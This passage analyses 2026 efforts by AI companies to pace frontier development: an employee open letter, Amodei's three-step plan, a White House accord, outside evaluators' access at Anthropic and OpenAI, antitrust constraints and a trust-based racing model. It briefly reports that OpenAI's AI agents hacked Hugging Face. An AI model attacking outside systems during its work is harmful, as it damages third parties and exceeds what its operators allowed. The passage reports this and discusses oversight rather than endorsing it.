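Managers as well as employees supported the next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's Superintelligence Lab.

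The signatories worried that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people can learn to control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such work. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for slowing down later, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the request in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

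OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured the statement, so it was a poor test of employees' power in Emerson's sense. Anthropic had said in June that it would be good to have the option to slow down, so its employees risked little by agreeing. The twelve hundred signatures are therefore weak evidence that staff can change a company's decisions.

These statements are better evidence of a shared norm. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wrote on the Pacing the Frontier (2026) website that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who thinks her company should be ready to slow down may keep quiet if she believes she is alone. Once she sees that chief scientists at rival companies agree, she can raise the subject without seeming odd.

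A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. The attack probably made people more willing to sign, but the idea didn't come from the attack, because Anthropic had proposed something similar the month before.

### The September pledges

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, summarises its three steps:

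- Each leading company would give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to development, with help from their governments.
- Governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within two days. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk's support was more limited. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public.

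On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins at AI wins.

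On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and didn't commit Meta to slowing down, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind.

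### What the evaluators were allowed to see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise first. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees, with company hardware and office space | Six people from Apollo for four months, and teams from the other three |
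| What they can examine | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Material for agreed topics, such as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Main restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publication | METR can publish, and can publicly question any redactions Anthropic requires | They can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |

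The details about Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's critics called its programme a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Access to Slack would matter because people are often franker with colleagues than with visitors. An engineer might tell a colleague that a test was rushed, then tell an evaluator that it went well.

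Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees fired by OpenAI, said the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. He knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators, but he may also have had a grievance about being fired. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for the evaluators' work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with them, and that they could ask to speak to other staff.

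In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as part of its promises under the White House accord and hadn't mentioned the pledge. The accord requires only independent assessment, which is easier to provide than employee-like access. Apollo still won some useful rights. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what an employee said.

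Both companies chose their own evaluators. Amodei compared the idea to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks don't choose their supervisors. Money and friendship could also make an evaluator less independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. It also alleges that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. The article is hostile to Amodei and gives little support for these claims, but METR and Accenture could confirm or refute them by publishing their sources of income.

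### Did anyone slow down?

In early November, METR published a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR was working on the review when Amodei called for a slower pace.

The result gives no sign that Anthropic had begun to slow down on its own, though it compares two years and so could miss a small slowdown in October. It doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since he wanted the companies to slow down together and they hadn't agreed to.

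METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before the company sold shares to the public, which suggests that outside reviewers have some independence. But readers could not check much of the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said the review had begun well before the September pledge, so the pledge can't have prompted it.

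The most definite slowdown was at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and work on its next model, Astra. The pauses were temporary. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

| Subject | What people said | What they promised | What had happened by the end of November |
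|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits | To seek a contract that fitted OpenAI's principles | The government banned Anthropic's technology; OpenAI and Google made deals |
| Tools for slowing down | Over 1,200 employees said the world might need them | Nothing, since they were asking the government to act | OpenAI proposed a way to measure the pace |
| Outside evaluators | Amodei and Altman said they should have employee-like access | To provide it | METR got something close to it at Anthropic; evaluators at OpenAI got less |
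| Slower development | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea | No fixed limit or date | OpenAI had paused some work after the July attack; new models kept appearing |
| White House accord | Six companies said they would police themselves | Internal controls and outside auditors | Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it when announcing evaluators |

### When trust is enough to slow down

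A company may want everyone to slow down but keep going because it expects its rivals to keep going. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Under some conditions, both sides race whatever they expect of each other. Under others, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.

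A small example with invented payoffs shows what trust can do. If Northgate and Southgate, the two imaginary developers, both slow down, each gets 5. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Let *p* be the probability, in Northgate's view, that Southgate will slow down. Northgate does at least as well by slowing down if:

5*p* ≥ 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which requires *p* ≥ 2/3

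If Northgate's leaders are 50 per cent confident in Southgate, they will race, but if they are 70 per cent confident, they will slow down. A long friendship between the two heads of safety, or a report from an evaluator Northgate trusts, could raise their confidence that much.

Now suppose that racing while the other company slows down is worth 6 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. Northgate then does better by racing whatever Southgate does, so it would race even if it completely trusted Southgate to slow down. It would slow down only if something changed the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. Amodei's call for government help makes more sense in this second case, and Trump's remark that the winner takes everything is an argument that the second case is the real one.

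Northgate also needs a way to tell whether Southgate has slowed down. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In November OpenAI published data on the perplexity of its models over time, and proposed using it to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text, so a rapid fall would indicate rapid progress. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. But companies can make a model much more capable through later training that perplexity doesn't capture, and outsiders would still need someone to check the published figures.

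### What antitrust law allows

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements simply to limit output, as illegal regardless of their actual effects.

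A deal to slow AI development could count as a limit on output. If a court treated it as one, Holland & Knight think even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save the deal. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

Suppose Northgate and Southgate both want to be more careful. These are some of their options, roughly from the safest to the riskiest in law:

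- Northgate announces that it will wait a month between testing a model and releasing it. Southgate thinks this is wise and independently decides to do the same.
- They pay for safety research together, while each sets its own timetable.
- They agree that neither will train a model above a certain size for six months.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which lets companies cooperate on research, gives them only partial protection from antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver, as *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) also notes. His first step, bringing in evaluators, needs no agreement between competitors. The companies have done more on this step than on the others, and antitrust law may be part of the reason.

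The law also discourages some of the behaviour that Coleman and Granovetter would expect to help. If the heads of two companies are old friends, a private call in which each promises to wait could persuade both to slow down. But a prosecutor might treat the call as evidence of an illegal agreement, so the companies' lawyers would probably not want them to make it.

However, antitrust law doesn't explain everything the companies failed to do, because any of them could lawfully have slowed down alone. Anthropic had made a general promise to do so but had already dropped it in February.

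### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative predicts an AI cartel, with rules that only established companies could afford to follow.

A slowdown could help or hurt the leading company, depending on its design, and the company could honestly use the word for either kind. Suppose Northgate is six months ahead of Southgate. If both slow to half speed, Southgate will need twelve months to reach the point where Northgate is today, so Northgate can sell the better product for twice as long. If only the most advanced company has to stop while it does more tests, Southgate will catch up in six months.

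Altman and Musk supported pacing although Anthropic might gain from it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, OpenAI would benefit from the first design almost as much as Anthropic. Musk's company trails them and has less to gain, but he also expected research to continue.

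A proposal's benefit to the companies that support it isn't a reason to reject it. Anthropic's response to a limit that would end its lead would be more revealing. Version 3.0 of its safety policy suggests that it wouldn't support one, because the policy allows the company to stop delaying a highly capable model once it loses its lead.

### Friends, incidents and governments

Incidents and government pressure explain the timing of these promises better than ties between rivals do, since most of those ties had existed for years. Amodei published his essay two months after the Hugging Face attack, which he cited as a reason to act. Altman made his pledge the day the essay came out. OpenAI's programme for evaluators came seven weeks after the White House accord.

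The effect of government pressure is easy to exaggerate, though. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement it quotes says only that the assessments support the company's commitments under the accord. California sued OpenAI over its safety practices in the same week that OpenAI announced the programme, but the lawsuit can't have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had already been negotiating with evaluators for at least a month.

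Ties may have influenced what the companies did more than when they did it. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in METR, which had helped develop the first safety frameworks and whose staff were already well known to both companies. Companies unfamiliar with METR might have chosen an accounting firm or asked for a government inspector.

Competition for staff may also have helped. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would be influence through dependence, in Emerson's sense. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some recruits may name a practice mainly to show they fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, OpenAI's recruiters should have reported before 12 September that candidates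 were asking about outside evaluators.

The scarce skills Belfield described therefore still seem to give AI workers some influence, perhaps more when they choose an employer than when they sign a letter. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. When it can, companies will need their researchers less, so researchers will find it harder to make them slow down.
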